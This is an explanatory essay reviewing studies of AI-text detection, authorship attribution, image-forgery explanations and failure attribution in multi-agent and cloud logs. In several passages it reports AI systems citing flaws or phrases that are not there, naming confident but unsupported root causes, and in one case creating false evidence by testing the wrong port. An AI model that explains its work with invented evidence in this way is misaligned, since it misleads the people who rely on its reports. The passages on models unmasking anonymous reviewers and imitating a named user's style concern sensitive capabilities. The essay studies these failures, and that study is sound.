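The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* asks experts to weigh their findings against at least two competing accounts and to state the background information they relied on. Experts should report how probable the findings are under each account, not how probable the account itself is, since the latter also depends on the rest of the evidence. The guideline covers opinions for use in court, not investigative leads, and a detector's unprompted guess that a text is "probably Claude" is closer to a lead. Some kinds of evidence also have their own rules on how conclusions are worded. The US Department of Justice, for example, bars its fingerprint examiners from testifying that two prints share a source "to the exclusion of all other sources".

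AI detectors show why it matters which probability an expert reports. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for 99.3% of the texts from Anthropic's models, but only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers were right.

### Human or AI

In May 2026, critics accused a writer of using AI for a story that later won the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Many people mocked Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, for asking Claude whether AI had written it. The writer was not found to have committed misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early in asking Claude, rather than naive.

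The evidence comes from 36,427 documents in 24 public collections. The detectors judged separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 94% to 95% accuracy on prose and 89% to 90% on ideas, averaged over the four combinations of human or AI prose with human or AI ideas.

Gemini 4 Carbon detected AI prose in 97.3% of entirely AI-written texts and in only one of 9,687 English texts written by people. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 9,400 for "AI-written" against "human-written", but this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single error.

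The likelihood ratio was much lower for recent news, at about 150. On 1,000 articles published in November 2026, after the release of every detector in the comparison, Carbon flagged 78.2% of those that the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 labelled AI and 0.5% of those Pangram labelled human. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so some of the apparent false alarms may be AI texts that Pangram missed.

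A magazine can estimate the chance that a flagged submission is AI-written. If 50 of every 1,000 stories are AI-written and the news figures apply, the detector will flag about 39 of those 50 and about five of the 950 human-written ones. A flagged story has roughly an 89% chance of being AI-written. With the error rates from the older texts, the chance would be above 99%.

The verdict also depends on what "AI-written" means. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. One of their collections includes versions in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. The three detectors were only 81% to 83% accurate on texts with human ideas and AI prose. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold, so its label can differ from the reference label without a detection error.

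Judging the prose and the ideas separately gives some information about how a writer used a model. When a model had written or edited the prose but the ideas were human, the three detectors recognised the ideas as human about 97% of the time. That could help a teacher distinguish a student who had a model polish an essay from one who had a model write it. The detectors did worse when a person had retold a model's ideas in their own words. They identified the source of the ideas correctly in 62% to 72% of these texts, and the test included only 50 of them.

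Opus 5.5's argument that a date before 2022 points to a human author is unreliable, but the dates seem to have had little influence on most of its verdicts. When Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, Opus changed at most four of its verdicts on either prose or ideas, no more than when it read the same text twice. Opus may tend to cite dates when it has already judged a text to be human on other grounds. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on dates, and it changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on ideas.

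### From the lab to the exact model

Accuracy drops at every step when the task is to identify which AI wrote a text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the test with 34 models from 11 labs and no list of candidates.

| Detector | Lab, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Lab, for the other eight labs | Lab, all texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
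| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol is among the best at telling AI from human prose, but it is poor at naming the lab whose model wrote a text. It answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for 93% of the texts. A detector's accuracy at identifying AI prose therefore does not indicate how accurate its attributions are.

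Part of the drop comes from the alternatives becoming more alike. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on student essays. A classifier quickly learned to separate ChatGPT's essays from human ones, but it learned slowly and erratically to separate ChatGPT's essays from those of another language model, GPT4All. In a plot of the features a classifier had learned, the human essays formed a distinct cluster, while essays by different models overlapped.

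Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *kNNProxy*. In random pairs of one AI text and one human text, their method scored the AI text as more machine-like about 99% of the time, but it picked the right source from a fixed list only 84% of the time. These are different measures, so the size of the gap means little.

Detectors also can't recognise a model whose writing was not in their training data. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but almost never for texts from 2026 models. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the model for about half of the older texts and none of the newer ones. This part of the drop may shrink for any given model as its writing spreads across the web and into training data, but by then the labs will have released newer models.

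The third cause is harder to remove. Labs sometimes train a model on another model's outputs (*distillation*), and the new model can inherit the other's style. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, but none by their successor, Kimi K3, whose texts it nearly always attributed to Claude. According to a US government advisory that Desai and colleagues cite, Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

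The resemblance seems to be real. An older statistical method, based on punctuation and how often a writer uses common words, also placed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (from the Chinese lab Zhipu) closest to a Claude model. This was true for stories, news and op-eds, even after the researchers allowed for the dense style that many recent models share.

How strong an "Anthropic" answer is as evidence depends on which other source is plausible. Fable 5.2 never gave that answer for the 674 texts from OpenAI and Google, so its true rate of making that error is probably below 0.5%. That puts the likelihood ratio for Anthropic against those two labs above 200, which is strong evidence. Against Kimi K3, the ratio is only about 1.1 (0.993/0.89), because Fable also attributes at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude, so the answer barely helps to tell the two apart.

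For the same reason, an answer that names a less famous lab can be more reliable. Fable 5.2 was right 79% of the time when it named one of the eight smaller labs and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI. These percentages come from a test in which every model wrote roughly 75 texts. "OpenAI" would be right more often in ordinary use, where far more people use ChatGPT than MiniMax.

### Trained systems and closed lists

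*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system trained specifically to attribute text to one of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. ATLAS adapts a language model separately to each family, so that each version learns to predict that family's writing. Each version then estimates the probability of every successive word in a disputed text. ATLAS attributes the text to the family whose version predicted the words best, while limiting how much any single word can affect the result.

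The researchers trained it on the oldest of four models in each family and tested it on newer models and on unfamiliar kinds of writing. The table compares its accuracy with that of DA-MTL, Rao and colleagues' system. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Test texts | DA-MTL | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar models and kinds of writing | 99.58% | 99.72% |
| New kinds of writing | 95.31% | 97.97% |
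| New model versions | 71.08% | 84.30% |
| Both new | 64.99% | 74.27% |

Under familiar conditions, the two systems perform almost equally well, and both look nearly perfect. An examiner who saw only the top row would badly overestimate how well they work on text from a new model.

ATLAS's 74.27% is for identifying whole model families such as Claude, not versions, which makes it close to the lab-level result in the other test. It is higher than Fable 5.2's 59.9% for labs, but ATLAS had only five possible answers, one of which was always right. On texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Fable 5.2 scored 99.8% without a list of possible answers, though its texts were longer, typically 900 to 2,000 words compared with 90 to 220 for ATLAS.

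A closed list raises accuracy by ruling out mistakes in advance. In the running example, model A1 has a probability of 0.34. If the system may choose only between A1 and B2, the probability of A1 becomes 0.34/(0.34 + 0.14), or 0.71. The increase comes entirely from assuming that A2, B1 and a human are impossible. If A2 is the real author, the system cannot be right.

Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 who had written each of 2,000 anonymous reviews for the 2020 machine-learning conference ICML. Without a list of candidates, it named the right person for 55.4% of them. When they told it to choose from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, accuracy rose to 76.1%. But the people who wrote 15.9% of the reviews had opted out of that list, so every permitted answer for those reviews was wrong, and the highest possible accuracy was 84.1%.

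A list of possible sources is legitimate when other evidence supports it, such as company records showing that staff could access only two models. The examiner should then state that the conclusion depends on the list and ask whether anyone could have used another model at home.

Distillation also makes it harder for trained systems to tell which model wrote a text, since a model trained on another's outputs can pick up its writing habits. Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to look for the "teacher" behind several models that other developers had trained on a known model's outputs, and it found the right teacher every time. This is useful to a lab that suspects a rival of copying.

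### Naming a person

Current models can sometimes identify the person who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55.5% of the full set of 15,136 ICML reviews, whose authorship had never been public. Its stated confidence was informative but understated its accuracy. On public texts, answers with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence.

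These averages hide large differences between people. Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and of none by people it rated as unfamiliar. If the real author is obscure, any name the model gives is probably wrong, and an examiner can't know in advance whether the author is obscure.

Much of the evidence may also come from the subject rather than the writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named an author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When Opus 5.5 saw the full text and had to name an author, it was right for 76%. The model can therefore name an author correctly largely by knowing who works on what, and the same evidence would fit a colleague with the same interests equally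 well.

A model can also imitate a person's style. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write comments in that Reddit user's style. Among users it knew well and could identify from their real comments, it then attributed at least one of two imitations to the imitated user in 45% of cases. An examiner who finds that a threatening message "sounds like" a prolific poster has to consider that someone may have asked a model to imitate that poster.

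### Images: the verdict, the generator and the flaws

An AI's answer about a suspicious picture may include a verdict that it is fake, the name of the generator and a list of visible flaws. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), at the University of Kent, tested the verdict and the list of flaws. They showed six models 50 real portraits and 350 AI-made ones from seven generators, and asked whether each was real.

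GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, at 78.8%, and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 the least, at 56.8%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. Accuracy also depended on the image generator. On average, the six models were right 80.6% of the time in the tests with images from Flux.2 Pro, but only 50.4% of the time in those with images from Gemini 3, which is no better than chance. The reliability of a "this is real" judgment therefore depends on which generator a forger might have used, which the examiner doesn't know.

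Salamon and colleagues did not find that a company's model was significantly better at spotting that company's images, so if Gemini calls a picture fake, that is no reason to think Gemini made it. A visible logo is more direct evidence of the generator, though anyone can crop one out or paste one onto a real photograph. Gemini detected all of its own images when they carried the logo and 90% after the researchers cropped it out.

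One researcher checked the flaws cited in the models' explanations for ten images, with five runs per image. Excluding two unusable cases per model left 288 answers, of which 207 had the right verdict. The researcher recorded no invented flaws. Salamon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were reasoning from the images, contrary to earlier warnings about hallucination.

That is better than most people would have predicted, but it is weak evidence. The audit's definition of a hallucination required a correct verdict, so if a model called a real photograph fake because of a non-existent flaw, the error would have been recorded only as a misclassification, though the researchers do describe the reasoning behind the wrong verdicts as coherent. The sample of ten images is also very small. If one image in five led a model to invent flaws, a random sample of ten would contain no such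 image about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and repeating the same ten images five times hardly changes that.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would show only that the flaws are in the picture, not that they led to the verdict.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that Meta uses on its platforms. One version also explains its answers about real social media posts. The paper reports an error rate for these explanations of below 5% for images and above 10% for videos. The most common error was to describe flaws that weren't there, such as "unnatural textures" in a normal part of the image.

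The error rate for images is low largely because of how Yang and colleagues counted errors. They marked an explanation as correct if at least one of its reasons was valid. If an explanation gives three reasons, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of being false, all three will be false only 3.7% of the time. An error rate below 5% is therefore compatible with a third of the cited flaws being imaginary. Anyone quoting a particular flaw needs the error rate per reason, which the study doesn't give.

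The training method helps explain the invented flaws. The researchers fine-tuned their model on explanations from another model, which was instructed to comment on the content, style and any local defects of every image. The new model then produced eight explanations per image, which the researchers sorted by whether the conclusion matched the label. An explanation with an invented defect passed as long as its verdict was right. A model trained this way learns to describe defects whether or not it has detected any.

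The published example is a picture of a mosque beside a pond, which the model labels AI-generated. The explanation cites slight inconsistencies in the reflection, with the caveat that skilful lighting could account for them. The only other reasons given are that the scene is too perfect and the building shows no wear, but a good architectural photographer could produce the same picture.

### Tying the explanation to the verdict

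*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes artefacts from evidence, which most explanations conflate. An *artefact* is a visible or measurable trace that may come from manipulation. It becomes *evidence* only if it supports the detector's decision. An explanation can fail by citing an artefact that isn't in the image, or by citing a real one that played no part in the decision.

EviDet first decides whether an image is real, fully synthetic or tampered with, meaning that someone has altered part of a real picture. It divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and scores each patch for how strongly it suggests the image is fake. During training, the system runs two checks on images it has recognised as fake. The verdict should stay the same when the system keeps the information from the high-scoring patches and suppresses the rest. If it sup­presses the high-scoring patches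 instead, its confidence that the image is fake should drop. Training penalises the system when either check fails.

A language model then writes the explanation from the detector's information, including this map. To keep the model from using stock phrases, EviDet compares each possible next word's probability with and without the map, and favors words that the map makes more likely. Suppose "blurred" has a probability of 0.30 with the map and 0.10 without, and "lighting" has 0.35 either way. On probability alone, the model would write "lighting". At one setting, EviDet scores each word by squaring its probability with the map and dividing by its probability without the map. "Blurred" then scores 0.90 and "lighting" scores 0.35, so the model writes "blurred".

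The method reached 99.4% accuracy on a standard three-way test. On a separate benchmark, it lowered the hallucination rate from 0.73 with ordinary text generation to 0.54, which is still far too high for anyone to repeat the explanations unchecked.

The map can show that a patch mattered without showing that "blurred" is the right description of it. The keep-and-suppress checks also run only during training, so nobody has tested the map for the disputed picture. An examiner can partly make up for this with the removal test from the previous section, by covering the region the explanation cites and then, for comparison, a region of the same size elsewhere. If the verdict changes only when the cited region is covered, that region probably mattered.

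### A report on one disputed story

Suppose a competition forbids AI-written prose but allows tools that correct spelling and grammar. The organisers have doubts about one entry, a 2,000-word story. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon both judge the prose to be AI-written and the ideas human, and both name Anthropic as the lab. Opus 5.5 also gives a 45% probability that the model was Claude Opus 5. It cites spaced dashes, an ending that echoes the opening, and a repeated phrase on page 3 that does not appear anywhere in the story. The author admits to using a grammar tool but nothing else.

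| Question | What the examiner may assert | What needs corroboration | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prose? | The wording is much more typical of AI prose than of unaided human prose | That a model rewrote the story, instead of correcting its grammar | A percentage for the author's guilt |
| Who had the ideas? | Both detectors judged them human | That the author planned the story alone | Any claim that the whole story is AI-made |
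| Which lab? | The style resembles Claude's, and some other labs' models share it | That the text came from Anthropic | The lab, unless the organisers need it |
| Which model? | Nothing | Any name at all | "Claude Opus 5, 45%" |
| Which features? | The dashes and the ending are in the text | That they influenced the verdict | The phrase on page 3, as evidence |
| Did the author break the rules? | Nothing | What the author did, and with which tool | Any finding of cheating |

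The claim about prose has a reasonable basis. On 200 recent stories, half of them in human prose, Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 98.7% of the time. The second detector adds less than it seems to, because strong detectors often make the same mistakes, as they did with Kimi K3.

However, the author says a tool only corrected the grammar, so the dispute is over whether the text was corrected or rewritten. The detectors' tests counted even light edits by a language model as AI prose. If the grammar tool uses such a model, the detectors could give the same verdict in either case, just as the culprit and the bystander could have the same glass on their jackets. Saved drafts or the tool's history would do more to settle the dispute than a third detector could.

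The lab and the model do not matter under the competition's rule. If they did matter, for instance in a complaint to the company, the examiner would need account records or confirmation from the provider. The invented phrase belongs in the working notes because it is a reason to trust this answer somewhat less. How much less depends on the detector's record with similar errors.

The conclusion that goes to the organisers could be this short:

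> This story's wording is much more typical of prose that an AI model wrote or edited than of prose a person wrote without AI help. The tests cannot show how much a model changed or which model it was. The author's saved drafts would help distinguish a rewrite from a grammar correction.

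## Tracing failures in AI agents and software

In many AI systems, several agents share a task. One agent plans, another browses the web, another writes code, and the system logs what each does. *Failure attribution* means reading the log of a run that ended in a wrong answer and naming the responsible agent and the decisive step, where a step is one turn by one agent. "Responsible" here means only that the agent caused the failure.

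The verdict is which agent caused the failure, and the attribution is which step did. Every step belongs to one agent, so a correct step also identifies the correct agent. But an agent may take dozens of steps, so someone who knows only the agent may still have to search through many of them.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failed runs. In each run, agents had tried to answer a question that required web searches, files or several stages of reasoning. An algorithm had assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, and these *generated* logs have five to ten steps. The other 58 logs, called *hand-crafted*, have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a system that engineers designed with five specialised agents.

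An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, the earliest is the reference answer.

Three experts took about 84 hours to label the logs, or 27 minutes per log. They did not rerun the tasks with the errors corrected, so they had to judge what would have happened. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, then discussed those until everyone agreed.

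The experts' written guidelines don't quite match the definition. The experts were supposed to choose the agent first, picking the one that made the most serious mistake if several had erred. Suppose a browsing agent misreads a date at step 4 and a coding agent makes a much worse error at step 9, and correcting either error would have saved the run. The answer is step 4 under the definition but step 9 under the guidelines. The experts were also supposed to pick an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

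The first results were poor. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When it saw a whole generated log at once, along with the correct answer to the original question, it named the right agent 54% of the time. It named the right step only 12.5% of the time, below the 19% expected from random guessing. When it saw the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it called a mistake, its step accuracy rose to 25.5% but its agent accuracy fell to 35%.

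The model's answers were more useful in aggregate. Across the hand-crafted logs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures. A team deciding which agent to improve first could have used that result, even though many individual answers were wrong.

### Results from October 2026

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on logs from the same benchmark. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with conditional fine accuracy in the third row.

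| | Hand-crafted logs (long) | Generated logs (short) |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 82.14% (64–92%) | 66.67% (54–77%) |
| Right step | 35.71% (21–54%) | 50.79% (39–63%) |
| Right step when the agent is right | 43% (26–63%) | 76% (61–87%) |
| Random guess, agent | 12.0% | 29.1% |
| Random guess, step | 4.2% | 19.1% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They assume test sets of 28 long, hand-crafted logs and 63 short, generated ones, the sizes that fit the published percentages. On that assumption, Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the long logs and the right step in 10, a ratio of 10/23, or 43%. For the short logs, the ratio is 32/42, or 76%. The random-guess rates come from Zhang and colleagues and cover the full benchmark.

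With so few logs, the ranges for agent accuracy overlap, as do those for step accuracy, so it isn't clear that Opus 5 is better at naming agents in long logs than in short ones. The ranges for conditional fine accuracy barely overlap, so that difference is probably real. Small gaps between models mean very little. For example, the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.29% on steps in the long logs, but it got only one more log right than Opus 5.

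Opus 5 did far better than random guessing at both the step and agent levels. In the long logs, its step accuracy was about nine times the chance rate and its agent accuracy about seven times, so its step score is low partly because there are many steps to choose from. For agents, a stronger baseline is to always name the agent most often at fault. Magentic-One has five agents, so this would be right at least 20% of the time.

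Specialised methods do about as well with a much older model. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o trace how information passed from step to step before deciding which agent and step to blame. On the full set of hand-crafted logs, their method named the right agent 74.14% of the time and the right step 32.76%. On the generated logs, it scored 66.67% and 50.00%. Conditional fine accuracy was therefore 44% and 75%, almost the same as for Opus 5. That two very different systems reached the same level weakly suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the logs and their labels.

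### Why the step is harder to name

Part of the reason is the number of steps. If five agents each take six steps in a 30-step log, a random guess among the right agent's steps has a 17% chance of being correct. If three agents each take three steps in a nine-step log, the chance is 33%. So conditional fine accuracy should be lower on long logs even if the model is equally skilled at long and short ones.

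Errors can also spread during a long run. An agent may copy a wrong figure at step 5, and the mistake may become obvious only at step 25, when several agents are already using that figure. A reader who looks for the step that seems most wrong will often pick a late consequence of the error.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with TraceElephant, its benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. For Magentic-One, an attribution method based on GPT-4o found the decisive step in 8% of cases when that step was in the first third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last third.

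Zhang and colleagues found that step accuracy was close to zero on hand-crafted logs of more than 90 steps. Liao and colleagues' method did better on long logs, so length doesn't make the task impossible.

A second reason is that a run can have more than one defensible decisive step. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent misses it. The run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error, so under their definition the checker is responsible. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Here that is the invented fact, so the first agent is responsible. A system that gave either answer would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, for both the agent and the step.

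Even with a single definition, experts disagree more about steps than about agents. Before they discussed their labels, the annotators of TraceElephant had an agreement score of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wrong or disputed labels therefore probably put a lower ceiling on scores for steps than on scores for agents.

The log may also leave out information needed to trace a failure. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. If an agent answers the wrong question, a reader can't tell whether it misunderstood its instructions or followed bad ones. Chen and colleagues judged that the failures in at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

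Their own benchmark includes the inputs, the tool records and a description of the system. With all of these, the GPT-4o method named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Conditional fine accuracy, the share of correct agent attributions that also had the right step, fell from about 46% to 31%, so missing information affects the narrower claim more. For teams that run their own agents, keeping complete logs may be the easiest way to improve attribution.

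### Knowledge that the model does not state

Another explanation, from Zheng and colleagues, is that a model may have information about the decisive step but fail to use it in its answer. They tested this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that combines a model's activations into a score. They trained the probe on logs with known answers, had it score every step of new logs, and took the highest-scoring step as its prediction.

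The probe beat every prompting method for all seven models tested, on both kinds of log. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the best prompt found the right step in 14% of the generated logs, and the probe in 48%. On the hand-crafted logs, the figures were 7% and 29%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

That name is stronger than the probe's results support. The probe learned from labelled logs, which the prompted model did not have. The probe might therefore have picked up regularities of the benchmark, such as which agents tend to fail, that the model never used as evidence of an error.

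A second experiment gives somewhat better support. The researchers found the parts of each model that attended most strongly to the decisive step, then fed the step those parts singled out into the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 14% to 30% on the generated logs, so the model could use at least some of the information. But the researchers again needed labelled logs to find those parts.

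All seven models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that Opus 5 has a similar gap, and its ordinary answers were more accurate than any of the probes.

### Allowing an error of a few steps

Engineers rarely look at one step in isolation, so an answer that is two steps off may be good enough. Both benchmarks include a version of step accuracy that counts an answer as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the reference. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole hand-crafted logs, its answer was within one step of the reference in 12% of cases, within three in 30% and within five in 43%.

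The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because two steps picked at random from a 30-step log are within five of each other 33% of the time. This chance rate falls to 11% in a 100-step log and rises to 80% in a ten-step log, and the high rate in short logs is why Zhang and colleagues left out the generated logs. A score with a tolerance therefore needs a separate chance rate for each log length.

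The benchmarks also count steps differently. Who&When splits Magentic-One's choice of the next agent into several steps, so "within three steps" can cover less activity there than in TraceElephant. A prediction within the step tolerance can also point to the wrong agent, because the next step often belongs to a different agent.

A better intermediate level would be a stage of the work, such as "the search for the source document, steps 8 to 14". Liao and colleagues' method already divides logs into consecutive subtasks. Every step belongs to one subtask, so the levels nest. An engineer can also act on a stage more easily than on a step number with a margin.

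### Cloud incidents: where, what and why

Large online services have the same problem. They consist of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one can cause errors in several others. An engineer may need to identify both the *affected component*, where users notice the trouble, and the *faulty component*, where it starts. The engineer may also need to know the *fault type*, such as a wrong port number, and the *root cause*, such as the configuration change that introduced it.

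*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could work out root causes from the text of incident reports. The researchers collected 950 reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed sentences that gave the cause away.

According to one report, Google customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours on July 18, 2022. A configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, caused the failure. A model correctly identified file uploads as the affected component but attributed the failure to "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads".

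This answer still scored well on measures of word overlap. Tran and colleagues explain that descriptions of root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The summary given to the model already describes A, so an answer that repeats A shares many words with the reference answer even if it gets B wrong.

Comparing meanings instead of words did not solve the problem. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, all eight models averaged between 77 and 83 out of 100 on every company's reports. But people who checked 375 causes predicted by three of the stronger models judged only 99 (26%) correct, and only seven of those were precise. GPT-4.1 was the newest OpenAI model among the three, so current models may do better.

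The models also seldom declined to name a cause, doing so in only 16 of the 276 wrong predictions. In the file-upload case, nothing in the summary pointed to a load balancer, so it would have been reasonable to conclude only that something in the path that handles file uploads had failed.

### Right component, wrong fault, and the reverse

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wording problem by having agents choose a component and a fault type from fixed lists. It covers 754 faults created in two demonstration systems, a shop with 11 services and a train-booking site with 41. It includes a recording of each broken system's state, so every agent can investigate the same incident with the same tools. The table shows results for three of the eleven models.

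| Model and system | Right component | Right fault type | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 86% | 69% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1, shop | 88% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-5, train booking | 70% | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, train booking | 67% | 79% | 64% |

On the shop, GPT-5 named the right component but the wrong fault type in 18% of cases. On the booking site, Qwen3.5-Plus more often made the opposite mistake, naming the right fault type but the wrong component in 15% of cases. Several of the booking site's services share one database. When the database fails, the errors appear in the logs of the services that use it, so an agent may recognise a database fault but blame a service whose logs show the errors.

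The component and the fault type therefore don't nest, and each needs its own score.

Averages can also hide poor results on difficult cases. On the booking site, GPT-5 fully diagnosed 88% of the faults that Wang and colleagues rated easy, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard faults were slowdowns in which every service could appear healthy.

### Right diagnoses without enough evidence

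Wang and colleagues also checked what the agents had looked at. For each fault, they listed the facts an investigator would need to establish, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. They counted an investigation as complete if the agent had retrieved all the facts on at least one route.

GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of cases correctly on each system. In 33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the booking site, it reached a correct diagnosis after an incomplete investigation. Roughly half of its correct diagnoses on the shop and 43% on the booking site therefore lacked sufficient evidence.

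In one booking-site fault, a login service tried to reach its database through port 34001 and failed to connect. The agent in this run correctly diagnosed a wrong port number, but it never checked which port the database was using (3306). The connection could also have failed because the port was right and the database was down.

To check whether the reference routes were too strict, Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at an error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent guessed. Only five used a valid route that the researchers had overlooked.

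A reader should discount a diagnosis substantially when evidence is missing. On the shop, GPT-5's diagnosis was right in about 90% of its complete investigations and 54% of its incomplete ones. On the booking site, the figures were about 96% and 49%. Incomplete investigations may be more common for difficult faults, so making an agent gather more evidence wouldn't necessarily raise 54% to 90%. Still, an engineer who sees that a key check is missing has good reason to do it before making repairs.

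*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studies how models reason when diagnosing failures. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios with six models. The models had to produce a ranked list of hypotheses, each with a location, a fault type, the path along which the fault spread, and a justification. The researchers catalogued 16 common reasoning failures and had a language model mark them in the transcripts to study which ones predict a wrong diagnosis.

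Wang and colleagues give examples of how such reasoning fails. Some agents blamed the component with the most conspicuous alerts, though a fault elsewhere had caused them. Some treated the absence of logs from a crashed service as a lack of evidence, when the missing logs were a clue. Others created false evidence by testing a connection on the wrong port and treating the resulting error as part of the incident.

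### When the agent is enough

Suppose five agents share a 30-step log equally, and an engineer checks one step at a time until the decisive one turns up. Without help, this takes 15.5 checks on average. If a model names the right agent 82% of the time, as Opus 5 did on the long logs, the engineer can start with that agent's six steps. The average becomes

0.82 × 3.5 + 0.18 × 18.5 = 6.2 checks

The 18.5 is the cost of a wrong agent, which is six wasted checks plus an average of 12.5 among the other 24 steps. Now suppose the model also names a step, which is right 36% of the time, and the engineer checks that step first. The average is then

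0.36 × 1 + 0.46 × 4 + 0.18 × 18.5 = 5.5 checks

If the engineer checks before acting, the broad answer provides almost all of the benefit, because naming the agent saves about nine checks and also naming the step saves less than one more.

Acting on the named step without checking is much riskier. If a fix takes two hours to write and test, and the named step is wrong 64% of the time, the engineer wastes 77 minutes on average. Reading the step first would take a few minutes.

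Sometimes the engineer needs only the agent's name to replace its model, repair a tool that only it uses, or send the log to the team that maintains it. The engineer also needs the step when different mistakes by the same agent need different repairs. Suppose a browsing agent opens an outdated page at step 6 and misreads a table on it at step 14. If the judging model identifies only step 14, engineers may improve how the agent reads tables, but the next run will still use the outdated page.

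An answer that a benchmark marks wrong can still lead to a good repair. In the case of the invented fact, correcting either the first agent or the checker would have prevented the failure. Improving the checker might be the better fix, because a better checker could also catch other agents' mistakes.

The most direct way to test a step suspected of causing a failure is to correct the error and rerun the task from that point. Chen and colleagues automated a short version of this. Their system tests up to three candidate steps by steering the agent away from the suspected mistake and checking the next three steps for improvement. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, while agent accuracy hardly changed. Before releasing a repair, a team should let the corrected run finish and repeat it several times, because an agent's behavior can vary between runs.

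### One answer or a shortlist

In the file-upload incident, Google's engineers disabled attachments and rolled back the load balancer's configuration. They could disable attachments knowing only which component was affected, and this did little harm because customers couldn't attach files anyway. But they needed to know the actual cause to choose the rollback. A team that trusted the model's answer would have searched the upload service and its database, when the fault was in another system.

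A ranked list would have helped that team more than one confident guess. Suppose a tool gives a database fault a probability of 0.4, a configuration change 0.3 and a code defect 0.2, leaving 0.1 for anything else. Checking the three named causes takes 60, 5 and 30 minutes respectively. If the team sees only the top answer, it spends an hour checking the database and has a 60% chance of finding nothing.

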